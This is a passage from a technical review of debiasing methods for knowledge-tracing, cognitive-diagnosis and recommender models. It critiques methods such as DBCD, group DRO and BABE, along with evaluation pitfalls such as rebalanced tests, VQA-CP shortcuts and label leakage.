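In the related task of cognitive diagnosis, a model uses a fixed set of a student's answers to estimate which topics the student has mastered. In *Debiased Cognitive Diagnosis*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a method, DBCD, for students who choose their exercises selectively or whose teachers cover only some exercises. They assume that hidden factors such as motivation affect both the choice of exercises and the results. Backdoor adjustment would require data on these factors, so DBCD instead makes two changes to an existing model.

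It first compresses all of a student's answers, along with the difficulty of the exercises, into one number per topic, and combines these numbers with the model's usual representation of the student. Then, for each recorded answer, it picks another exercise on similar topics and penalises the model if its scores for the two exercises differ. For scores a and b, the penalty is

−[ a × ln(b) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − b) ]

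The second exercise is supposed to be a counterfactual, but DBCD has no information about how the student would have done on it. The penalty assumes that similar exercises are about equally hard. If students get one fractions exercise right 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, the penalty still pulls the two scores together. It also favours confident scores, since two scores of 0.8 incur a penalty of 0.50 and two scores of 0.99 incur only 0.06. DBCD includes a term that counteracts this, but at the best settings on ASSISTments it had only a tenth of the penalty's weight.

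Yang, Duan and colleagues tested DBCD with six models, partly on test sets they had resampled to make the missing answers more uniform. The AUCs on these sets were

| Model | ASSISTments 2009 | With DBCD | Junyi | With DBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.690 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MIRT | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| NCD | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| KaNCD | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
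| KSCD | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.814 |
| HyperCD | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.818 | 0.819 |

The older, simpler models, DINA and MIRT, improved a lot, while the strongest ones hardly changed. If DBCD mainly corrected selection, the gains should be larger on the resampled sets than on the ordinary ones, but they were about the same (0.017 compared with 0.015 on ASSISTments, and 0.017 compared with 0.018 on Junyi), though even a resampled set contains only answers that students gave. Removing the compressed summary of the student's answers hurt performance more than removing the penalty, so simple models may benefit mostly from a better summary of the record. With MIRT on ASSISTments, DBCD improved the ranking of answers but raised the typical error from 0.447 to 0.457 on the ordinary test, perhaps because the scores became too confident.

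Adaptive tests have a similar selection problem, because they give easier questions to people with lower estimated ability. To reduce this bias, *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bai and Hong, 2025) mixes examinees' records to create more examples that go against the usual pattern.

### Giving small groups more influence

Rare users can get poor predictions even when no answers are missing. In ordinary training, a group with 10% of the cases has 10% of the influence on the average loss. Group reweighting gives every group the same influence, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) considers only the group with the largest loss. If R_g is the average loss in group g, which has n_g of the n cases, and there are G groups, the quantities to minimise are

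- ordinary training: Σ (n_g / n) × R_g
- group reweighting: Σ (1 / G) × R_g
- group DRO: the largest R_g

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Both methods require a group label for every training case.

These methods can work well if the data contain a reliable signal that the model underuses. In the earlier two-feature model, the shortcut was right in 90 typical cases and wrong in 10 atypical ones. Giving the two groups equal influence cuts the initial push on the shortcut's weight from 1.2 to 0 and leaves the push on the signal's weight at 0.5, so the model learns the signal from the start.

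They work much less well if the model lacks evidence. In the earlier group of 1,000 students, 900 get 80% of questions right and 100 get 30% right. For a student who has not answered anything yet, the methods give

| | Score | Log loss, majority | Log loss, minority | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| Group reweighting | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
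| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The robust methods move the score towards the minority's success rate without adding any information about the student, so predictions get worse for the majority. When 75% of new students' answers are right, for example, 0.50 is a poor forecast.

The choice of groups matters too. In research on images, a group usually combines the correct label with the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. The equivalent in tutoring would put right and wrong answers on an easy topic into separate groups. Both methods would then predict a 0.5 probability of success for all the answers they can't tell apart, even on a topic where students succeed 80% of the time. Grouping students by their earlier success rates is safer, and a company can calculate those rates from its own records. Personal attributes are harder to obtain, and reweighting by poverty made no difference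 in the Eedi data.

These methods can also fail when a large network memorises the small groups. Group DRO therefore needs strong limits on the size of the model's weights. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so that small groups count for more.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network and needs fewer group labels. It assumes that an ordinary network has learned the signal but that its last layer gives the signal too little weight. Researchers freeze the other layers and refit the last one on a small set with equal numbers of cases from each group, preferably cases not used to train the network. In the knowledge tracing model of Piech and colleagues, this would keep the 200 numbers that represent each student but relearn the weights that turn them into scores for each exercise.

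These methods do well on the bird photographs, which have plenty of group labels. Ordinary training got 60.0% accuracy on the worst group, while the published results that Garg and colleagues compile are 90.7% for group DRO and 92.1% for DFR.

### Eight examples per group

Small groups are often much smaller than that. Delzer and Bender compared five remedies on images of synthetic squares, celebrities' faces, ovarian follicles and tissue examined for the spread of breast cancer, using nine datasets in all. In eight of these, they limited the data to 800 training and 200 validation images and made the shortcut so strong that each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. They applied each remedy to the same biased network. Averaged over the nine datasets, the results on test images were

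| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The two ClArC methods find the direction in the network's internal vectors that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD alters an image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

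CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to treat all methods equally, refitted the network's last layer on images from the original training set, usually 32 of them. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so there was little error left to learn from. On the follicle images, where the refitting set had 93 images per group, DFR raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

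The validation sets were too small to choose settings reliably. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model is right 70% of the time on that group and another 50% of the time, the better model will score higher only 47% of the time, tie 36% of the time and score lower 17% of the time. On one dataset of faces, group DRO had lower worst-group accuracy with the true group labels (4.8%) than with labels inferred by an error-prone method (40.8%). Delzer and Bender think the small validation sets are the most likely reason for such reversals.

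A tutoring company has thousands of answers, but answers from the same student are correlated, and each answer is noisy. The company may therefore need many students in each subgroup to tell whether a robust model is better for that subgroup.

### Inferring groups from errors

Several methods try to find the groups automatically. The simplest, JTT ("just train twice"), trains a model, treats the examples it got wrong as the minority group, and trains again with more weight on them. Garg and colleagues compile results in which JTT reaches 86.7% accuracy on the group of bird photographs where it performs worst. Their own method sends the examples a model gets wrong to a separate branch of the network and repeats the process. It sent 82% of the landbirds shown against water to branches for hard cases.

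Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, instead measure how much closer each case is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. They split the cases at the median of this measure and look for features that work in both halves. They then refit the last layer of each saved version of the network and keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across the benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best comparable method. But refitting the layer and choosing the version still require group labels for the validation data, so the method removes only part of the labelling work.

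Using a model's errors to decide which cases to upweight works badly when labels are noisy. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that mislabelled cases also produce large losses, so they get more weight too. They instead weight each training case by how well it matches a small reference set with reliable group labels and extra minority cases.

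A student's slips and lucky guesses have much the same effect as wrong labels. *Bias-Amplification and Bias-Elimination Framework for Debiased Cognitive Diagnosis* nevertheless applies the idea to tutoring. Its method, BABE, deliberately trains one model to rely on students' past success rates, then uses that model's outputs to weight the answers for a second model. Answers that contradict a student's past success get more weight.

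Suppose a model correctly predicts that one student gets 80% of questions right and another gets 30%. Doubling the weight of the strong student's wrong answers would lower the first prediction from 0.80 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. Doubling the weight of the weak student's right answers would raise the second from 0.30 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.46. BABE's weights are more elaborate, but they shift predictions in the same way, so they would make correct predictions worse.

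BABE is meant to stop models from overestimating strong students and underestimating weak ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite error, which Stinar and colleagues found in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing when they studied weaker readers. A company would have to check which way its model errs before using either remedy, since the wrong one would increase the error.

### What each remedy needs

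The requirements of these methods and the causal ones differ as follows:

| Method | What it needs | Skew it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Correct propensities, none of them zero | Selective recording | A few answers with large weights dominate |
| Doubly robust training | Correct propensities or correct guesses about missing losses | Selective recording | Both models miss the reason for skipping |
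| DBCD | Similar exercises that are about equally hard | Selective recording | Scores for easy and hard exercises converge |
| Group reweighting and group DRO | A group label for every training case | Rare users | The model memorises small groups or gives vague scores |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set and a representation that contains the signal | Rare users | The smallest group has too few cases |
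| Inferred groups | Errors that identify atypical users, and usually some group labels | Rare users | Noise looks like a minority |
| Backdoor adjustment, as in DecRS | A correct graph, an observed confounder and overlap | Unequal success rates | The average replaces useful evidence about the user |
| Counterfactual subtraction, as in CORE and DisKT | A correct graph and a meaningful blank input | Unequal success rates | The subtraction removes useful evidence |

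Some of these methods can be combined. For example, training DisKT with TSDR raised its AUC on eight of nine datasets. Cui and colleagues correct for the influence of a question's usual answer, which is a separate problem from having few answers from weak students.

Propensities have a practical advantage over group labels and causal graphs because a service can record some of them exactly. When tutoring software picks an exercise partly at random, it can store the probability of that choice along with the student's answer. The service still has to estimate the probability that a student skips an exercise, but if it logs which exercises it offered, it can separate answers missing because the student skipped the exercise from those missing because the software never offered it.

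## Testing whether a debiased model is better

The choice of test heavily affects whether a debiased model looks better than an ordinary one. Held-out answers from the same records contain the same skew as the training data, so they can favour a model that relies on it. Researchers have built tests and metrics to avoid this problem, but some of them give a method a higher score for ignoring useful information.

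### What a rebalanced test rewards

Cui and colleagues tested CORE on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question. Such a test creates what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls prior shift, where the base rates of the outcomes change but cases with a given outcome look the same as before.

Let π be a question's base rate of right answers, and let x be everything the model knows about the student. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a right answer are

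P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [P(x | right) / P(x | wrong)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Rebalancing picks at random among the right answers and among the wrong ones, so the first factor stays the same. Only the base rate changes, from π to π′. In logarithms,

new log-odds = old log-odds − ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(π′ / (1 − π′))

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) gives the equivalent formula for problems with many possible outcomes. If π is 0.8 and π′ is 0.5, the last term is zero and the formula subtracts ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This lowers a score of 0.70 (log-odds 0.85) to 0.37 (log-odds −0.54). The adjustment changes the prediction from a right answer to a wrong one without using any new information about the student.

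With only two outcomes, this adjustment is the same as moving the cutoff, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. Here the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.8, so the model predicts a right answer only for students who are more likely than usual to give one.

The effect on test results can be large. Suppose students get an easy question right 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. On the easy question, half the students have a 95% chance of success and half have a 65% chance. On the hard one, the chances are 35% and 5%. A model that knows all these chances exactly would get the following results:

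| | Correct scores | Scores after subtracting base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy, rebalanced test | 50% | 73% |
| AUC for both questions together, ordinary test | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| AUC for both questions together, rebalanced test | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| AUC within each question, either test | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Subtracting the base rates raises accuracy on the rebalanced test by 23 points and AUC by 0.15, but the last row shows that the model is no better at telling stronger students from weaker ones.

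CORE's subtraction follows a different formula but also lowers scores on easy questions relative to hard ones. Some of its gain appears before the subtraction, so undoing base rates can't explain all of it. But Cui and colleagues compared CORE with models whose scores still included the base rates. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary model after subtracting each question's base rate from its log-odds, which requires no causal graph and no retraining. *Prior2Posterior* suggests using the base rate implied by the model's own average predictions, since a model may not have learned the true one. Researchers could also report AUC within each question, which neither rebalancing nor the subtraction changes, except by chance.

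The rebalanced test also describes a situation that a tutor is unlikely to meet, because it selects answers by their outcome and a tutor has to select students before they answer. If the tutor gave the easy question only to the weaker half of the students, the success rate would fall from 80% to 65%, and the original score of 0.65 would still be correct. Adjusting it for the new base rate with the prior-shift formula would wrongly lower it to 0.46.

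Even the size of a model's errors depends on the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that prior shift, a change in the base rate, leaves errors in log-odds unchanged but can make errors in probability larger or smaller. For example, a model that gives a score of 0.80 when the true chance is 0.70 is off by 0.10. If the base rate then shifts from 0.8 to 0.5, the score becomes 0.50 and the true chance becomes 0.37, so the error grows to 0.13.

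### Guessing the opposite answer

Researchers working on models that answer questions about pictures ran into this problem earlier. Their standard test, VQA-CP, groups the questions in an existing dataset into 65 types by their first few words and rearranges the data so that the usual answers to each type differ between training and testing. If "yes" is the usual answer to "Is there a…" in training, "no" is usually more common in the test. Niu and colleagues used this benchmark to test the method that CORE adapts.

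Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easy it is to do well on VQA-CP without understanding pictures. One of their methods never looks at the picture. It counts the training answers to each type of question, inverts the frequencies so that rare answers become common, and guesses at random. Another trains an ordinary model and then rules out whichever answer the model considers most likely. A third also trains the model on questions paired with random pictures, and penalises it for giving the correct answer a high score in those cases. The accuracy of these methods was

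| | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | All questions, ordinary held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Best published result for each type | 72.8% | 31.1% | 47.2% | – |
| Inverted random guesses | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Top answer ruled out | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| Random pictures, strong penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
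| Random pictures, weaker penalty | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% |

Random guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. With the strong penalty, the random-picture method scored 55.4% on the whole test, against 52.0% for the best published method, but it lost more than ten points on ordinary data. With the weaker penalty, it lost about five points on ordinary data and gained two points on the other questions, where guessing hardly helps. Teney and colleagues think this gain may be a real improvement.

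They found three faults in how researchers used the benchmark. Most methods exploited the known difference between the training and test answers, by design or inadvertently. Many researchers also used the test set to choose settings, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Finally, they usually checked performance on ordinary data by retraining the method on a different dataset with more balanced answers, which hides how much accuracy the method loses. On ordinary yes/no questions from the VQA-CP training data, inverted guesses were 15 points less accurate than plain random guesses, but on the balanced dataset the difference was only about one point. The slight gain that Niu and colleagues report on ordinary data probably comes from a retrained model too, so it is weak evidence of how their method affects accuracy there.

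Teney and colleagues recommend setting aside 8,000 ordinary questions and testing the same trained model on both sets. They also want future benchmarks to include several kinds and degrees of shift, so that a method can't do well by anticipating only one. This advice has had limited influence on knowledge tracing. Three years later, Cui and colleagues used only rebalanced tests in their main comparison of CORE with other models. Zhou and colleagues then found that CORE did worse than the model it was meant to improve on all 11 ordinary tests.

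Some recommender tests have a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues used a rebalanced test in which popular items are much rarer than in the training data. A method can do well on this test by ranking popular items lower for everyone, so DecRS's large gain on electronics is weak evidence that it models individual tastes better.

### Two measures of bias

Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also measured bias directly. Wang and colleagues used C_KL, a measure from Steck's work on calibrated recommendations, which compares the mix of genres in a user's history with the mix in the top 20 recommendations. If p is a genre's share of the history and q its share of the list, the basic formula is

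C_KL = Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over genres

For a user whose history is 70% action films and 30% romances, a list with the same mix has a C_KL of 0, while a list with 90% action films and 10% romances has a C_KL of 0.15. C_KL depends only on the mix of genres, so a list of fourteen bad action films and six bad romances would also score 0.

C_KL also penalizes lists that match a user's new tastes, although users whose tastes change are the ones DecRS is supposed to help most. If this user now prefers 30% action films and 70% romances, a list with that mix has a C_KL of 0.34, which counts as more biased than the list with 90% action films. It would be better to compare the list with the mix of films the user later chooses and likes, although a list could match that mix and still contain the wrong films.

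Zhou and colleagues designed a measure for knowledge tracing, E_KL, that applies the same formula to a model's wrong predictions. For each topic, p is the share of those predictions where the student's answer was right, and q is their average score. The p values are scaled to add up to 1 across topics, as are the q values.

This measure can prefer a coin toss to a perfect forecast. In the earlier example of an easy topic with an 80% success rate and a hard one with 20%, the perfect model had an E_KL of 1.61. Now replace the model with a coin that assigns a score of 0.51 or 0.49 at random. On the easy topic, 80% of the coin's wrong predictions are right answers, with an average score of 0.494. On the hard topic, the figures are 20% and 0.506. The E_KL is therefore

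0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.494) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.506) = 0.20

The coin scores well only because it mispredicts both right and wrong answers on each topic. DisKT's low E_KL may reflect better predictions or just a different pattern of mistakes, and we can't tell which from E_KL alone.

### When the answer leaks into the input

Label leakage can distort comparisons in knowledge tracing even on ordinary tests. Many questions involve more than one concept. To predict whether a student will solve 4 − 2 + 3, for example, a model may need to account for both addition and subtraction. Many models split the answer into two steps, one per concept, and mark both steps right or both wrong. If the test then goes through the steps one by one, the model already has the student's result on the addition step when it predicts the subtraction step, so it can copy that result.

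Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *pyKT*, measured the effect of leakage on nine or ten models per dataset by comparing the step-by-step test with one in which the model must predict all of a question's concepts before it sees the answer. Leakage raised AUC by an average of 0.084 on ASSISTments 2009, which has 1.20 concepts per question, and by 0.131 on Algebra 2005, which has 1.36. On two datasets with about 1.01 concepts per question, it raised AUC by less than 0.01.

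Leakage can also change which model scores higher. When both models were scored concept by concept on Algebra 2005, AKT had a higher AUC than DKT with the leak (0.931 compared with 0.922) but a lower one without it (0.809 compared with 0.815). Liu and colleagues found the leak in several public implementations and believe it explains why they couldn't reproduce many published results on these two datasets. The leak may also have contributed to the unusually high AUC that Piech and colleagues reported on ASSISTments.

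A leak during training lowers a model's score on a leak-free test, because the model learns to copy the answer from the previous step and does worse when it can't. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings*, prevented this by hiding the answer until the last of a question's steps. On a leak-free version of the ASSISTments 2009 test, this raised AUC from 0.699 to 0.719 for DKT and from 0.733 to 0.754 for AKT. When they duplicated every concept to make the leak worse, AUC without this protection fell to 0.631 for DKT and 0.636 for AKT, while the protected versions hardly changed.

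These gains of about 0.02 are nearly as large as DisKT's average advantage over its best rivals. A new model that avoids the leak could therefore appear to beat an older one because the older one learned to copy. Researchers may also pick the wrong version of a model. Predicting a question's concepts independently takes so much computation that developers usually do it only for the final test and use the leaky method to choose between versions (Badran and Preisach, 2024, *KTbench*).

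The comparison by Zhou and colleagues probably avoids the problem, because they turned each combination of concepts into a single new concept. Each answer is then one step, so the model has nothing to copy. Their AUCs for DKT support this. They are 0.759 on ASSISTments 2009 and 0.778 on Algebra 2005, far below the 0.826 and 0.922 that Liu and colleagues found with leakage.

However, merging concepts turned EdNet's 189 concepts into 1,769, and a model that identifies questions only by their concepts can no longer detect when two combinations share a concept. This could lower the scores of some models compared with DisKT. In the 2025 study by Badran and Preisach, AKT with separate concepts and hidden answers reached 0.741 on a different sample from the same Korean test-preparation service. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, AKT reached 0.700 and DisKT 0.738. The samples and record lengths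 differ, so this is only a hint that AKT could have done better.

The case of CORE is less clear. Cui and colleagues used the pyKT code for the rival models, but their description of the setup doesn't specify which kind of test they ran. Their original ASSISTments 2009 test itself probably did not leak. DKT, DKVMN and AKT had an average AUC of about 0.76 on it, which matches the leak-free results of Liu and colleagues, whose leaky results average 0.83.

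The rival models may still have learned to copy during training. CORE can't learn to copy because it averages the vectors of a question's concepts instead of splitting the question into steps. Badran and Preisach found that averaging alone raised AUC on ASSISTments 2009 by 0.008 for DKT and 0.015 for AKT. This could account for a small part of CORE's advantage on that dataset. Checking this would require retraining the rival models with averaged vectors.

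### Later data and randomly chosen items

Testing on later data shows whether a correction works under the changes that actually happen. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind, training on the earliest 80% of the ratings and testing on the latest 10%. DecRS's gains are therefore gains in predicting later choices, which makes them more convincing than its low C_KL. It is still unclear whether the causal adjustment produced those gains.

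Cui et al. and Zhou et al. instead tested on students held out from the same datasets. A tutoring company could train a model on one school year and test it on the next, when the students, teachers and mix of exercises may all have changed. Some base rates would shift a little and others a lot, but they would not all move to 50%, so a correction that helps only at 50% would improve predictions little.

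Later data still contain only the exercises or films the service chose to show. To test a model on the rest, the service has to show users some items at random. Many recommender tests instead use random items that are missing from the user's record. The user may never have seen those items, so their absence doesn't mean the user rejected them.

Randomly shown items are also a fairer way to compare two models, because neither model influenced which items were shown. Suppose a tutor has 10,000 students who answer 100 questions each, and it picks one question in 20 at random. This gives 50,000 answers to random questions. If 10% of the students are atypical, about 5,000 of those answers come from them, which is enough for a useful test. A film site would learn less from showing films at random 50,000 times, because if users chose only 1% of those films, there would be 500 positive cases.

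When exercises are selected at random, the model's own recommendations don't determine which data it is tested on, although students can still skip questions. A model that does well on such data predicts well on unfamiliar choices, which a tutor needs to do when selecting the next exercise. Good results wouldn't prove that the model's causal graph is correct.

### Calibration for atypical users

The most direct way to test whether a model relies too much on past success is to check its calibration among students with the same score but different records. Researchers would group students by their early answers and compare the model's scores with their later answers. A debiased model is better for atypical students if its scores are closer to their actual success rates, without being much further off for everyone else.

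Such a test needs many answers. Suppose the 5,000 random answers from atypical students are split evenly among ten score ranges, with 500 in each. If the true success rate in one range is 70%, the measured rate has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The margin is wider in practice because answers from the same student are related. The test could easily detect a gap of ten points, but not one of two.

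None of the tests of CORE, DisKT or DecRS described so far makes this comparison. But Zhou and colleagues report the root mean squared error of the scores, which penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration. DisKT had the lowest error on all 11 datasets. Its error was 0.459 on EdNet, against 0.473 for the best rival, and 0.309 on the database course, against 0.327. A method that only removed the questions' base rates would increase this error on an ordinary test, so DisKT's scores seem to be better forecasts overall. But the error is an average, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts are better for weak students who fail easy questions.

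### Trials with real users

A model that predicts better may not help students learn or viewers find films they enjoy. To find out, a service would have to assign users at random to the ordinary model or the debiased one and compare the two groups' outcomes. Wang and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all tested their methods on recorded data instead.

Wang and colleagues ruled out experiments that change user representations, but a trial of DecRS itself would be much simpler because it wouldn't need to change them. The service would only have to show some users recommendations from DecRS and other users the ordinary ones.

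The choice of outcome matters as much as the randomisation. A tutor can raise students' success rates by giving them easier exercises, so a trial should use a common test that the tutor doesn't choose. It should also record how long students practised, because a cautious tutor may teach them more only by assigning more work. Similarly, a recommender can get more clicks without satisfying users more. Ratings after viewing, or whether people keep using the service, would be better measures of satisfaction.

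Effects on learning may be small, which makes trials expensive. Let d be the difference in average test scores divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

15.7 / d² students

If d is 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 students in each group, or 3,140 altogether. If the service expects only atypical students to benefit, and they make up 10% of students, it would need to enrol about 31,400 students to include 3,140 atypical ones, unless it could identify them beforehand from their records and enrol only them. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise these numbers, because students in the same class tend to have similar results.
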